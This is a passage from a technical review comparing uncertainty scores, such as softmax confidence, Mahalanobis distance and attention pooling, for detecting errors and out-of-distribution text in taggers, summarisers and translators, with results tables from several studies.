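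The other three are fine-tuned BERT models, one of which uses dropout. SNGP BERT replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data. DDU BERT, short for deep deterministic uncertainty, fits a mixture of Gaussians to the last layer's features with Gaussian discriminant analysis, which uses one Gaussian per class. Its additional score is the log density of a feature vector $z$ under the whole mixture:

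$$\log p(z) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, p(z \mid k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of class $k$ and $p(z \mid k)$ is its class density. A low value suggests unfamiliar input. Unlike the Posterior Network, DDU fits its class densities after the network has learned its task.

For the two tagging tasks, a sentence's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its tokens. Using the most uncertain token instead gave similar results. Ulmer and colleagues left padding out of the averages so that it can't distort them. They treat OOD detection as a check on the quality of the uncertainty scores and don't recommend the scores as detectors for practical use.

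### Results on whole sentences

The table gives the AUROC and AUPR, in per cent, for separating foreign sentences from familiar ones. Three models failed to train properly on the English data.

| Model | English AUROC | AUPR | Danish AUROC | AUPR | Finnish AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88 | 60 | 50 | 14 | 63 | 69 |
| LSTM with dropout | – | – | 60 | 21 | 51 | 59 |
| ST-τ LSTM | – | – | 54 | 15 | 62 | 69 |
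| Bayesian LSTM | 86 | 59 | 65 | 31 | 51 | 60 |
| LSTM ensemble | 92 | 71 | 60 | 18 | 67 | 74 |
| BERT with dropout | 80 | 53 | 86 | 46 | 64 | 70 |
| SNGP BERT | – | – | 86 | 49 | 54 | 63 |
| DDU BERT | 88 | 62 | 86 | 39 | 61 | 69 |

On Danish, all three BERT models reached 86%, while the plain LSTM did no better than chance. Pretraining made no such difference on Finnish, where the LSTM ensemble did best with 67%. The Finnish AUPRs are higher only because foreign sentences were more common in that test. Detectors close to chance had AUPRs of about 59% on Finnish and 14% on Danish, so the base rates must have been close to those figures.

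The foreign Finnish text may not have differed much from the training text. To check their choice of test sets, Ulmer and colleagues trained a simple language model on each training set and measured its perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. Perplexity rose from 53 on familiar English test requests to 120 on foreign ones, and from 419 to 524 on Danish, but fell from 1,375 to 1,285 on Finnish. They suggest that Finnish word formation, which joins many endings to a stem, makes all Finnish text hard to predict. The best AUROC was highest on English and lowest on Finnish, the same order as the changes in perplexity.

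The Danish result comes from only 109 tweets. Many of them were long, and the LSTMs worked with sequences of 35 tokens while the BERT models used 128, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

The Gaussian density showed no visible benefit. The table uses the best of several uncertainty scores for each model, and for Ulmer and colleagues' DDU BERT that was softmax confidence, the simplest baseline, in all three languages. If the density was among the candidates, as it was in their plots, it never did better than softmax confidence.

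SNGP BERT detected Danish tweets as well as the other models did, although it labelled only 22% of the news tokens correctly on average, so a model can evidently separate two sources of text without tagging either one well. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across training runs, so some runs must have failed almost completely.

### Unfamiliar tokens with correct labels

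DDU BERT labelled 92% of Danish news tokens and 89% of tweet tokens correctly. For 1,000 tokens from each source, this gives the following counts:

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| News token | 920 | 80 |
| Tweet token | 890 | 110 |

An error detector should flag the 190 tokens in the right-hand column, while an OOD detector should flag the 1,000 tokens in the bottom row. Only 110 tokens are in both.

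Suppose an error detector were perfect and gave every correctly labelled token the same low score. A tweet token would then outrank a news token only if the tweet token was wrong and the news token was right. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for detecting tweet tokens is

$$50\% + \frac{e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}}}{2}$$

where $e_{\text{out}}$ and $e_{\text{in}}$ are the error rates on foreign and familiar tokens. With error rates of 11% and 8%, the perfect error detector would reach 51.5%, barely better than guessing. On Finnish, where DDU BERT's error rate rose from 13% to 19%, it would reach 53%.

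A perfect OOD detector would be just as disappointing for someone who wants to correct mistakes, because it would flag all 1,000 tweet tokens, 89% of which need no correction.

Most Danish tokens have the O tag, which keeps accuracy high on tweets. DDU BERT's macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, fell from 25% to 17%, so the tagger got worse at entities. A table of only entity tokens would probably show more overlap between errors and foreign tokens.

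Error detection also becomes a better substitute for OOD detection as the tagger makes more mistakes on the new text. In the financial study by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen made mistakes in 34.3% of sentences from filings but in about 95% of tweets. Applied to whole sentences, the formula gives a perfect error detector an AUROC of about 80% for recognising those tweets.

Uncertainty also varies with the type of token. In word-by-word plots, Ulmer and colleagues found that it dropped on punctuation and rose on word pieces and some names. A model may therefore be less uncertain about a comma in a tweet than about a surname in a news article. In their Finnish examples, disagreement between runs or ensemble members usually accounted for little of the uncertainty, although in theory this is the part that should rise on unfamiliar input.

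### Uncertainty and loss on each token

Ulmer and colleagues also checked whether the models were less certain about tokens with a higher loss, the penalty that training assigns to a prediction. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.5 means that uncertainty and loss rank three out of four pairs in the same order. The table lists these values beside the AUROC for detecting Danish tweets.

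| Model | AUROC, Danish tweets | $\tau$, Danish news | $\tau$, Danish tweets | $\tau$, familiar Finnish | $\tau$, foreign Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LSTM ensemble | 60% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| BERT with dropout | 86% | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| SNGP BERT | 86% | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| DDU BERT | 86% | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

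On Danish, the models that best detected out-of-distribution text were worse at identifying which of its labels were likely to be wrong. DDU BERT distinguished tweets from news, but its $\tau$ fell by more than half on the tweets. The plain LSTM could not distinguish the two at all, but its uncertainty ranked the tokens within tweets almost as well as those within news.

Ulmer and colleagues conclude that LSTMs give more reliable uncertainty on foreign text than fine-tuned models do. The Finnish results don't support this as a general rule, since DDU BERT had the highest $\tau$ on both kinds of text. $\tau$ also favours softmax confidence. With the usual loss, a correctly labelled token's loss is the negative logarithm of its confidence, so ranking such tokens from highest to lowest loss is the same as ranking them from least to most confident. A high $\tau$ is thus weaker evidence of error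 detection than a high AUROC for separating wrong labels from right ones.

For whole sentences, most of the correlations in the two tagging tasks were negative. DDU BERT had a $\tau$ of −0.24 on Danish news and −0.38 on tweets, so it tended to be more certain about sentences with a higher loss. The 2022 text describes the opposite relationship. Ulmer (2024) restates the study in the doctoral thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, calls the result "the antithesis of the desired outcome" and suggests that a few token scores distort the sentence average. In the English task, the model makes one prediction per request and every $\tau$ was between 0.57 and 0.87, which fits this explanation.

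### More training data

The Danish models trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 sentences. More data helped the BERT models detect tweets and generally improved their tagging. The LSTMs' results changed little, except for the ensemble's. On Finnish, the AUROCs stayed about the same with between 5,000 and 10,000 training sentences.

However, the correlation between uncertainty and loss on Danish tweets was highest for the models with the least training data. Ulmer and colleagues are referring to this correlation when they write that more data can make uncertainty worse on out-of-distribution text. Adding training sentences might therefore make a model's uncertainty better for detecting tweets but less useful for finding the tagger's errors in them.

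They speculate that longer fine-tuning makes a pretrained model forget features that would otherwise raise its uncertainty, but they don't test this directly. DDU BERT's correlation on tweets fell early in training and then recovered, so steady forgetting can't explain the whole pattern.

### Mahalanobis distance as an error detector

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested only error detection. They fine-tuned ELECTRA, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters, on a tenth of the CoNLL-2003 training data and repeated each experiment with six random seeds. They tested on the benchmark's own newswire, so none of the results below cover out-of-distribution text.

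They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve. They accepted tokens one by one, from most to least certain, and kept a running count of errors. If one of five tokens is wrong, the count is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 when the wrong token comes last and 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 when it comes first. A good detector puts the errors last, so a smaller area is better.

| Score | Tokens | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 6.08 | 18.81 |
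| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.04 | 15.79 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis distance | 10.33 | 17.05 |
| The same, with spectral normalisation | 7.21 | 17.29 |
| The same, with a penalty on confident errors | 6.82 | 16.92 |
| The same, with a penalty on scattered classes | 10.01 | 17.67 |
| SNGP | 56.43 | 44.80 |
| Ensemble | 4.02 | 13.18 |

On tokens, the area for the Mahalanobis distance was 70% larger than for softmax confidence. The results for the distance varied a lot between seeds (standard deviation 3.55), but chance would not easily explain the difference. The token results contradict the claim by Vazhentsev and colleagues that the distance improves on softmax confidence on all datasets, although the claim holds for their three sentence classification tasks and for whole sentences in the entity task.

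The sentence-level results are harder to compare because the methods combine token scores differently. The distance method scores a sentence by its most unusual token, while the other methods add up the uncertainty of all tokens. This difference could explain the distance method's advantage over softmax confidence, which is also small compared with the variation between seeds.

A distance score may miss errors because many wrong labels come from ambiguity between known classes. If a tagger labels "Washington" as a place when it refers to a person, the token's features may lie close to the centre for locations, giving a small distance even though the softmax probabilities may be split between the two types. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out more generally that OOD detection needs only the uncertainty caused by missing training data, whereas error detection also needs the uncertainty caused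 by ambiguous or noisy data.

Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since sentences can be ambiguous too, yet the distance reduced the area from 22.32 to 13.69 in paraphrase detection. The entity tagger also has a dominant O class and, with so little training data, probably few examples of some entity tags. Both make class centres less useful, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

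Monte Carlo dropout did not meaningfully improve error detection on tokens. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried a version that repeats only the last layer, using sets of active neurons chosen to differ from one another. It required less than 0.5% of the extra computation that full dropout does and scored 6.08 on tokens, the same as softmax confidence. Only the ensemble was clearly better. Part of its lead may come from making fewer mistakes, which shrinks the area even if the ranking is no better.

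SNGP did by far the worst, and its accuracy on Danish news was 22%. These results suggest that its Gaussian-process output layer does not transfer easily to tagging, at least in these implementations.

### What regularising the features changes

Spectral normalisation is meant to stop the network from distorting distances. At every training step, it divides the weight matrix $W$ of a layer near the output by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector:

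$$\tilde W = \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert_2}$$

Dividing the features by a constant after training would leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the covariance matrix would scale accordingly. Any benefit must therefore come from what the network learns during training with the normalisation. The normalisation reduced the area on tokens from 10.33 to 7.21. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind the method covers ordinary residual networks and doesn't in general apply to the attention layers of models like ELECTRA.

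The penalty on confident errors compares predictions in pairs. If a wrong prediction has higher confidence than a right one, the penalty adds the squared difference to the training loss. For instance, a wrong label at 95% and a right one at 80% add $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The penalty reduced the area on tokens to 6.82, even though it acts on the softmax probabilities and not on the distances.

The penalty on scattered classes pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. On its own, it hardly changed the token result for the distance to class centres, even though this measure should benefit most from it. Combining the penalty with spectral normalisation gave a result of 6.90.

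None of these versions did better than plain softmax confidence, which scored 6.08. The penalties made softmax confidence slightly worse on tokens, at 6.84 and 6.51. Regularisation therefore recovered most of the performance lost by using the distance, but gave no reason to prefer the distance to softmax confidence for finding wrong entity labels.

### Newer comparisons

Later work has mostly kept the softmax probabilities and added to them. *ALIEN* (2025) adds an output head that learns to improve on the entropy of the probabilities. It detected the errors of entity taggers with an AUROC of 89.6% on CoNLL-2003 and 91.1% on the noisier WNUT-2017, and had the best average rank among the methods tested.

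The same study weakens the case for using the distance on sentences. On CoLA, which involves judging whether English sentences are grammatical, the plain Mahalanobis distance detected errors with an AUROC of 62.2%, compared with 77.0% for entropy. Vazhentsev and colleagues had found the distance better than softmax confidence on CoLA. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they show that the distance doesn't always detect errors better in sentence classification.

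Combining Mahalanobis distance with softmax confidence may work better than using either alone. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) tests such a hybrid on sentence classification in several languages, including changes of domain and language. The hybrid was consistently good at ranking predictions by reliability, but its calibration was much weaker, so its values were a poor guide to the actual chance of an error. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) also adds other features to softmax confidence, for entity tagging in medical text.

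Model size also affects which score detects errors best. Zheng and colleagues repeated their financial test with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion. The probability of an entity's words had been the best guide to errors on tweets, but its AUROC fell from 72.1% to 63.8% with the larger model. Agreement between samples was now slightly better, at 66.3%, though they trained the larger model only once.

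Agreement between samples can also be misleading. On tweets, the smaller model repeatedly labelled prominent capitalised words as people or organisations in all five samples, so its most consistent answers were often wrong. Zheng and colleagues did not build the domain check they recommend, but they suggest starting with statistical tests that compare whole collections of text.

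## Judging a whole sentence from the features of its tokens

A tagger labels tokens, but the system using it often has to make decisions about whole sentences, such as whether to process a sentence or send it to a person. On tweets, Sjögren and Trygg found that class-conditional distances worked well for whole sentences, although they had failed for individual tokens.

### Pooling features or combining scores

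One way to score a sentence is to pool its token vectors into a single vector, usually their average $\bar z$, and measure how far that vector lies from the pooled vectors of the training sentences. The other way is to score each token and then combine the scores. For generated text, *Confidence, Not Perplexity* (2025) uses the average token confidence as a guide to overall quality and the lowest to find the weakest spot.

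Pooling can combine many weak signals. Suppose every token of an out-of-distribution sentence deviates by half a standard deviation in the same direction. An out-of-distribution token then scores higher than an in-distribution one only 64% of the time, which is an AUROC of 64%. The average of 16 independent tokens has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single token, so the same shift equals two standard deviations and the AUROC rises to 92%. The tokens of a real sentence influence one another, so the actual gain is smaller.

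Averaging can also hide a single odd token. A token four standard deviations from the centre would be conspicuous on its own, but it moves the average of 16 tokens by only one standard deviation of that average. Pooling ignores word order too, except for whatever information about it the network has encoded in each token's features.

If one uses the same centre and covariance matrix for tokens and averages, the two approaches differ by exactly one term:

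$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d^2(z_i) \;=\; d^2(\bar z) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i-\bar z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\bar z)$$

The last term measures how widely the tokens spread around their own average, which pooling discards. Suppose every familiar sentence has one token near $(1,0)$ and one near $(-1,0)$, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each point. The variance across all familiar tokens is about 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically.

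| Tokens of the sentence | Average | Highest value of each feature | Mean token distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0), familiar | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1), foreign | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 10 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0), foreign | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The average can't distinguish the second sentence from the first, but the other two methods can. Only the average detects the third sentence, where each token looks normal but the combination is new.

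### The tagger's features pooled by sentence

Sjögren and Trygg represented each sentence by the highest value of each of their tagger's 128 features across its tokens. On tweets, every distance score then had an AUPR of at least 87%, and DIME, the distance to a plane fitted to the training features, had 93%.

It is unclear what the class-conditional versions measured here, because a sentence has no part of speech of its own and the published description doesn't say which class centres they compared the pooled vectors with.

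The base rate, the share of test sentences that are tweets, is also missing, but it can be estimated from the earlier figures. A fifth of the NLTK sample is about 783 sentences. At 15 tokens per tweet, there were about 560 tweets if the test used only the 2016 test portion, and about 1,900 if it used the whole collection. The base rate would then be 42% or 71%, compared with 30% or 59% for tokens, because tweets are shorter than newspaper sentences. The higher base rate alone would raise a precision of 80% to 87%, so it could account for much of DIME's improvement. It can't account for the class-conditional scores, since a detector that guesses would have a precision of no more than 71%.

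Length may also have contributed to the result. If all tokens came from one distribution, the average of 15 tokens would have 1.7 times the variance of the average of 25, so short texts would tend to lie farther from the centre even if none of their words were unusual. Taking the highest value is also sensitive to length, because a longer sentence has more chances to reach a high value. Comparing tweets with newspaper sentences of the same length would show how much of the result depends on length.

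Phrases of random words were much harder to detect. DIME reached 59%, and no other distance exceeded 50%. The number of phrases isn't published, so it is unclear how far these figures are from guessing. However, DIME had detected the same kind of phrase reliably when applied to each token separately. Max pooling keeps only the highest value of each feature, regardless of which word it came from, so it probably loses most of the evidence of odd word combinations. Average pooling gave similar results on tweets and slightly worse ones on the phrases.

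Class centres fit whole sentences more naturally when the network classifies whole sentences. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) tested the Mahalanobis distance on requests to dialogue systems and found little difference between the class-conditional and label-free versions. Both beat plain Euclidean distance by a wide margin, and the label-free version's performance fell less when training data were scarce. With only five or ten examples per class, the covariance matrix is hard to estimate reliably. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) gets its best results in this setting with a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one.

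### Averaged features in text generators

Most further work on pooling concerns models that generate text, such as summarisers and translators. These models write new text instead of labelling the tokens they read, but they also compute a vector for each token, so the pooling problem is the same.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents the method that later work revised. A conditional language model has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The method represents each input by the average of the encoder's last-layer vectors over its tokens, and each output by the same average from the decoder. It then fits one Gaussian to the averages of the training inputs and another to those of the reference outputs. There are no classes, so each Gaussian has a single centre.

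They also adapt relative Mahalanobis distance by subtracting the distance to a Gaussian fitted to a broad collection of web text instead of the training data. A positive score then means that the input looks more like general web text than like the training data. Another variant uses a logistic regression trained to separate the web text from the training data. The two methods are closely related because the relative distance becomes a linear classifier when the two Gaussians have equal covariance matrices.

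Their summariser was trained on BBC articles. The table gives the AUROC for detecting two kinds of out-of-distribution text, CNN and Daily Mail articles and Reddit posts.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Input, plain distance | 65.1% | 97.4% |
| Input, relative distance | 82.8% | 99.8% |
| Input, logistic regression | 99.7% | 100% |
| Output, perplexity | 42.4% | 90.9% |
| Output, average softmax confidence | 34.3% | 87.7% |
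| Output, plain distance | 94.4% | 98.5% |
| Output, relative distance | 95.8% | 99.8% |

Perplexity and average confidence, which both combine token scores, did worse than guessing on the other news publishers' articles. The model was more confident when summarising CNN articles than BBC articles. One common failure was to output "All images are copyrighted" as the summary of a CNN article. Averaging ten runs with dropout raised the AUROC for perplexity only to 49.7%.

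In the translation tests, relative distance failed to detect legal texts as out-of-distribution, but rejecting them would not have helped users. Its AUROC on these texts was only 38.9%, so it tended to rank them as more familiar than the in-distribution test sentences. Of the distinct words in the legal texts, 48.8% also occurred in the training data, and the model translated these texts better than its own held-out test data, with an automatic quality score of 0.78 against 0.67.

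Ren and colleagues therefore also used the scores to decide when to withhold an output. Across in-distribution and out-of-distribution articles together, human ratings of the summaries had a rank correlation of 0.30 with perplexity, 0.39 with the relative distance of the output, and 0.42 with the sum of the two scores' percentile ranks. On the in-distribution BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.26 with perplexity but only 0.05 with relative distance. Relative distance could be used to distinguish the sources, but it was almost no use for ranking summaries of BBC articles.

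Averaging remains common. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library for uncertainty scores, averages the token vectors, excluding padding, before measuring Mahalanobis distance. Image detectors usually average too, but Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Catalyst* that this discards useful statistics of the image features.

### Attention pooling in AP-OOD

Hofmann and colleagues call averaging the main limitation of the method for text generators, and illustrate it with pairs of tokens much like those in the first table. Their detector, AP-OOD, replaces the average with learned weights.

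It starts by splitting the Mahalanobis distance into directions. One can write the inverse covariance matrix as a sum $\Sigma^{-1}=\sum_j w_jw_j^\top$, for example by taking its eigenvectors and scaling each by one over the standard deviation along it. The squared distance then becomes

$$d^2(\bar z)=\sum_j\left(w_j^\top\bar z-w_j^\top\mu\right)^2$$

In each direction, it compares one number for the sentence with one number for the training data. AP-OOD keeps this form but pools the tokens separately for every direction, with attention weights that depend on how well each token $z_s$ matches $w_j$:

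$$a_{js}=\frac{e^{\beta w_j^\top z_s}}{\sum_{t}e^{\beta w_j^\top z_t}},\qquad \bar z_j=\sum_s a_{js}z_s$$

AP-OOD computes the training value the same way, pooling over all training tokens at once. With $\beta=0$, the pooled value is the ordinary average. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the highest value of any token along $w_j$. AP-OOD therefore ranges between average pooling and the maximum that Sjögren and Trygg used, but it learns the directions along which it pools.

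The sentences in the first table illustrate this with $w=(1,0)$ and $\beta=2$. In the familiar sentence, the tokens have values of 1 and −1 along $w$ and receive weights of 98.2% and 1.8%, so the pooled value is 0.96. The training data have about the same pooled value, so the squared distance is close to 0. In the sentence with $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, both tokens have a value of 0, so the pooled value is 0 and the squared distance is 0.93.

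This direction misses the sentence with two tokens at $(1,0)$, whose pooled value is 1. The opposite direction, $w=(-1,0)$, catches it because the pooled value is −1 while the training data again give 0.96, a squared distance of 3.9. A single direction isn't enough, and the full detector learns hundreds of them.

#### Training with and without foreign text

The unsupervised version learns the directions by minimising

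$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^2(Z_i)-\sum_j\log\lVert w_j\rVert^2$$

where $Z_i$ holds the token vectors of training text $i$. The first term makes training texts score low. On its own it would shrink every $w_j$ to zero, which the second term prevents. The language model itself doesn't change.

The supervised version also uses a set of auxiliary foreign texts. It treats $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability that a text is familiar, and adds a penalty of $-\lambda\log(1-e^{-d^2})$ for each foreign text. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 2.35 for a foreign text with a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.05 for one with a squared distance of 3.

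#### Results on summaries and translations

The table below gives the unsupervised results for a summariser trained on BBC articles. Averages are over four foreign sets: CNN and Daily Mail, other news publishers, Reddit, and chat dialogues. The last column is the share of foreign texts accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Deep SVDD, the strongest earlier method on this measure, trains a small network to map the averaged features of familiar text into a tight sphere.

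| Features and detector | AUROC, CNN and Daily Mail | Average AUROC | Foreign texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, Mahalanobis | 69.0% | 88.4% | 39.7% |
| Input, Deep SVDD | 75.8% | 91.6% | 27.8% |
| Input, AP-OOD | 97.5% | 98.9% | 4.7% |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 62.7% | 86.0% | 41.5% |
| Output, Deep SVDD | 66.6% | 88.3% | 32.3% |
| Output, AP-OOD | 93.5% | 96.4% | 16.3% |

The gain on input features is large, and the Mahalanobis baseline there is close to what Ren and colleagues had published. The output baseline is much lower than theirs. On CNN and Daily Mail, Ren and colleagues reported 94.4% for the plain distance, while Hofmann and colleagues got 62.7%. Ren and colleagues' average over the same four sets was 96.2%, practically the same as AP-OOD's. The baselines differ possibly because Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to reference summaries, while AP-OOD's procedure uses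 text that the model generated. Until someone explains the difference, the evidence that attention pooling helps is much stronger for inputs than for outputs.

Detection was harder in translation. AP-OOD raised the average AUROC over eight out-of-distribution sets from 71.0% to 74.8% on inputs and from 74.4% to 77.4% on outputs, compared with the best earlier method. It still accepted 75.3% of the out-of-distribution sentences when judging inputs and 70.4% when judging outputs.

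Training on out-of-distribution examples helps a lot. With 10,000 web texts as these examples, AP-OOD accepted only 0.11% of out-of-distribution articles using the summariser's input features, though logistic regression on the plain averages of those features accepted only 0.97%. In translation, the share of out-of-distribution texts accepted fell to 49.4%, but AP-OOD still accepted 96% of the legal texts.

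The unsupervised version also uses some foreign data, because Hofmann and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the number of directions by testing on web text. The choice of $\beta$ matters moderately. On input features, the average AUROC stayed between 95% and 99% for $\beta$ from 0.25 to 2, but fell to 84% at $\beta=0$.

That last figure is below the 88.4% of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, although the two formulas can coincide at $\beta=0$. The gap may come from the training objective. Without attention, the optimum for each direction is where the training texts vary least, and the objective allows several directions to converge to the same one. The ordinary distance is therefore a fairer baseline than $\beta=0$ for measuring what attention adds.

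AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds for a batch of 32 texts, compared with 0.5 for the Mahalanobis distance and 28 for the encoder. This adds little to the running time of a summariser, which needs about 35 seconds to write the summaries, but proportionally more to that of a tagger, which has no such slow step.

Nobody has reported results for AP-OOD on a tagger. It could in principle use a tagger's token vectors unchanged, but its attention weights may not show which words are unfamiliar. When Hofmann and colleagues examined summaries of unfamiliar texts, they found it hard to trace the unfamiliarity to one token or a small group of them.

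### Measuring each token before averaging

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) measures the Mahalanobis distance of every generated token and then averages the distances, instead of averaging the token features first. The method is meant to find bad answers, so the results concern error detection rather than out-of-distribution text.

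They fit a single centre and covariance matrix at each layer, using only tokens from answers that were good enough. On two question-answering sets, this selection raised their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, by 0.2 to 0.3. The ratio is 0 if answers are rejected at random and 1 if the worst answers are always rejected first.

Distances between averaged token vectors mostly scored about 0 or below. Computing a distance for each token and then averaging the distances did better on every dataset except one set of dialogue summaries, where the two methods scored similarly. This may be partly because averaging the vectors first discards the spread of the tokens around their average. But the token method also fits its covariance matrix to token vectors instead of averaged ones, so the methods differ in more than the order of the steps. The middle layers usually worked best for token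 distances, while the last layer was usually better for averaged vectors.

Vazhentsev and colleagues combine the layers by compressing the layers' scores to ten numbers, then training a linear regression on those numbers and the probability of the whole answer to predict answer quality. The regression reached 0.82 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.41 for the probability alone. The method added less than 8% to the model's running time.

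The regression transferred poorly to new kinds of text. When it was trained on other datasets and tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its score dropped from 0.35 to 0.12. The answer's probability scored 0.28, as did a more cautious combination of that probability with the distances.

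## Why the same detector succeeds in some tests and fails in others

Distance to class centres failed on tweet tokens but beat softmax confidence at finding unknown slots. The two experiments differ in the kind of shift, the network, the classes and the distance formula, so either result could have several causes. The table compares the main experiments on these points, and its last column shows whether separate class centres or class densities helped.

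| Experiment | Shift | Encoder | Classes | Level | Score and measure | Foreign data used for tuning | Did class information help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging, Hendrycks and Gimpel | Newswire to tweets and weblogs | LSTM from scratch | 45 tags | Token | Softmax; AUROC, AUPR | None | Not tested |
| Part-of-speech tagging, Sjögren and Trygg | Treebank to tweets and random phrases | LSTM from scratch | 47 tags | Token | Mahalanobis; AUPR | Only for the input change | No, it made detection worse |
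| The same tagger | The same | The same | Unclear | Sentence | Mahalanobis; AUPR | Only for the input change | Unclear, all distances detected tweets |
| Slot filling, Wu and colleagues | Unknown slot types | BERT and LSTM | Up to 33 known slot types on Snips at 15% | Token | Euclidean; F1 | Thresholds | Separate slots beat one slot class |
| Entity recognition, Zhang and colleagues | Newswire to Wikipedia | BERT and others | 4 entity types and O | Entity | Evidence; AUROC | None | Not tested |
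| Entity recognition, He and colleagues | Held-out entity types | Trained with the densities | Up to 12 entity types | Entity | Class density; AUROC, AUPR | Choice of uncertainty measure | No label-free density tested |
| Entity recognition, Ulmer and colleagues | Danish news to tweets | Fine-tuned BERT | Entity tags | Sentence | Class density; AUROC, AUPR | Choice of score | No gain over softmax |

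The studies also judge success against different baselines. Wu and colleagues compared class centres with softmax confidence but not with a distance that ignores the labels, so a single centre might have done just as well on their slots. Of the studies in the table, only Sjögren and Trygg's compared class centres with a single centre on the same tokens and features, and the class centres did worse.

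### New classes and new domains

Class-based scores did well on held-out slot and entity types and badly on tweets, so the kind of shift is an obvious suspect. Arora and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such a difference in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They divide a text's features into semantic features $s$, which depend on the label, and background features $b$, which don't. In a movie review, "best" is semantic and "movie" is background. If the two groups are independent, the correct class probabilities are

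$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The confidence of a perfect classifier doesn't depend on the background features. A change in them, however large, therefore leaves that confidence the same, but it can alter the probability of the whole text.

Their experiments mostly support this. They compared softmax confidence from RoBERTa with perplexity from the language model GPT-2. When the foreign texts belonged to new classes, softmax confidence did better on both pairs of datasets. On news topics, for example, its AUROC was 78.9%, against 60.2% for perplexity. When the domain changed, perplexity did better on 11 of 12 pairs. When a classifier of short movie reviews received Yelp business reviews, perplexity had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 57.5% for softmax confidence.

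Arora and colleagues did not test distances, but their model predicts that the class-conditional distance should detect a shift in background features. Suppose there are 200 features with a variance of 1 within each class, and a new domain shifts 160 background features by half a standard deviation each. If the classes are well separated, the squared distance to the nearest centre averages 200 for texts from the original domain and 240 for texts from the new one. The distance then has an AUROC of about 90%, while softmax confidence stays at 50%. By this reasoning, the distance should have detected the tweets.

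The calculation assumes that the network's features still contain the background information. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that training for a task can remove much of it. The paper applies the same class-conditional Mahalanobis distance to RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. Four of its tests change the domain and four introduce new classes. The table gives average AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance and for the nearest-neighbour distance, which measures how far a text lies from a nearby training example and needs no class centres.

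| Features | Score | New domain | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Class-conditional distance | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Pretrained | Nearest-neighbour distance | 92.7% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuned | Class-conditional distance | 72.3% | 88.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Nearest-neighbour distance | 72.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Softmax confidence | 65.5% | 77.8% |

Fine-tuning lowered the class-conditional distance's detection score by 21 points on new domains and raised it by 14 on new classes. The starting model, the distance and the test texts stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning. The nearest-neighbour distance, which doesn't use class centres, changed in the same way, so class centres aren't responsible for these opposite effects.

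The two token experiments fit the pattern. Sjögren and Trygg's tagger learned its features entirely from tagging and was then tested on text from another source, while Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and tested it on new slot types. But this is weak evidence because the experiments differ in so many ways, and some results don't fit. DIME and the within-plane distance detected tweets using features from Sjögren and Trygg's tagger, so training had not removed the information needed to detect them. The class-conditional distance itself worked on whole tweets.

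A test by Baran and colleagues also doesn't fit the pattern. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on news headlines and gave it tweets about similar topics. The nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 92.9%, compared with 74.8% for softmax confidence. The tweets were about three times as long as the headlines, which may have made them easier to detect. When they built headlines from random words of the same news categories, the distance reached only 67.6%. Random phrases were similarly hard to detect from the 2021 tagger's pooled features.

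### Tight and broad classes

Tags also differ in how varied their words are. There are only a few determiners, and they share one function, while nouns include thousands of words with many meanings. But the class-conditional distance uses the same covariance matrix for both.

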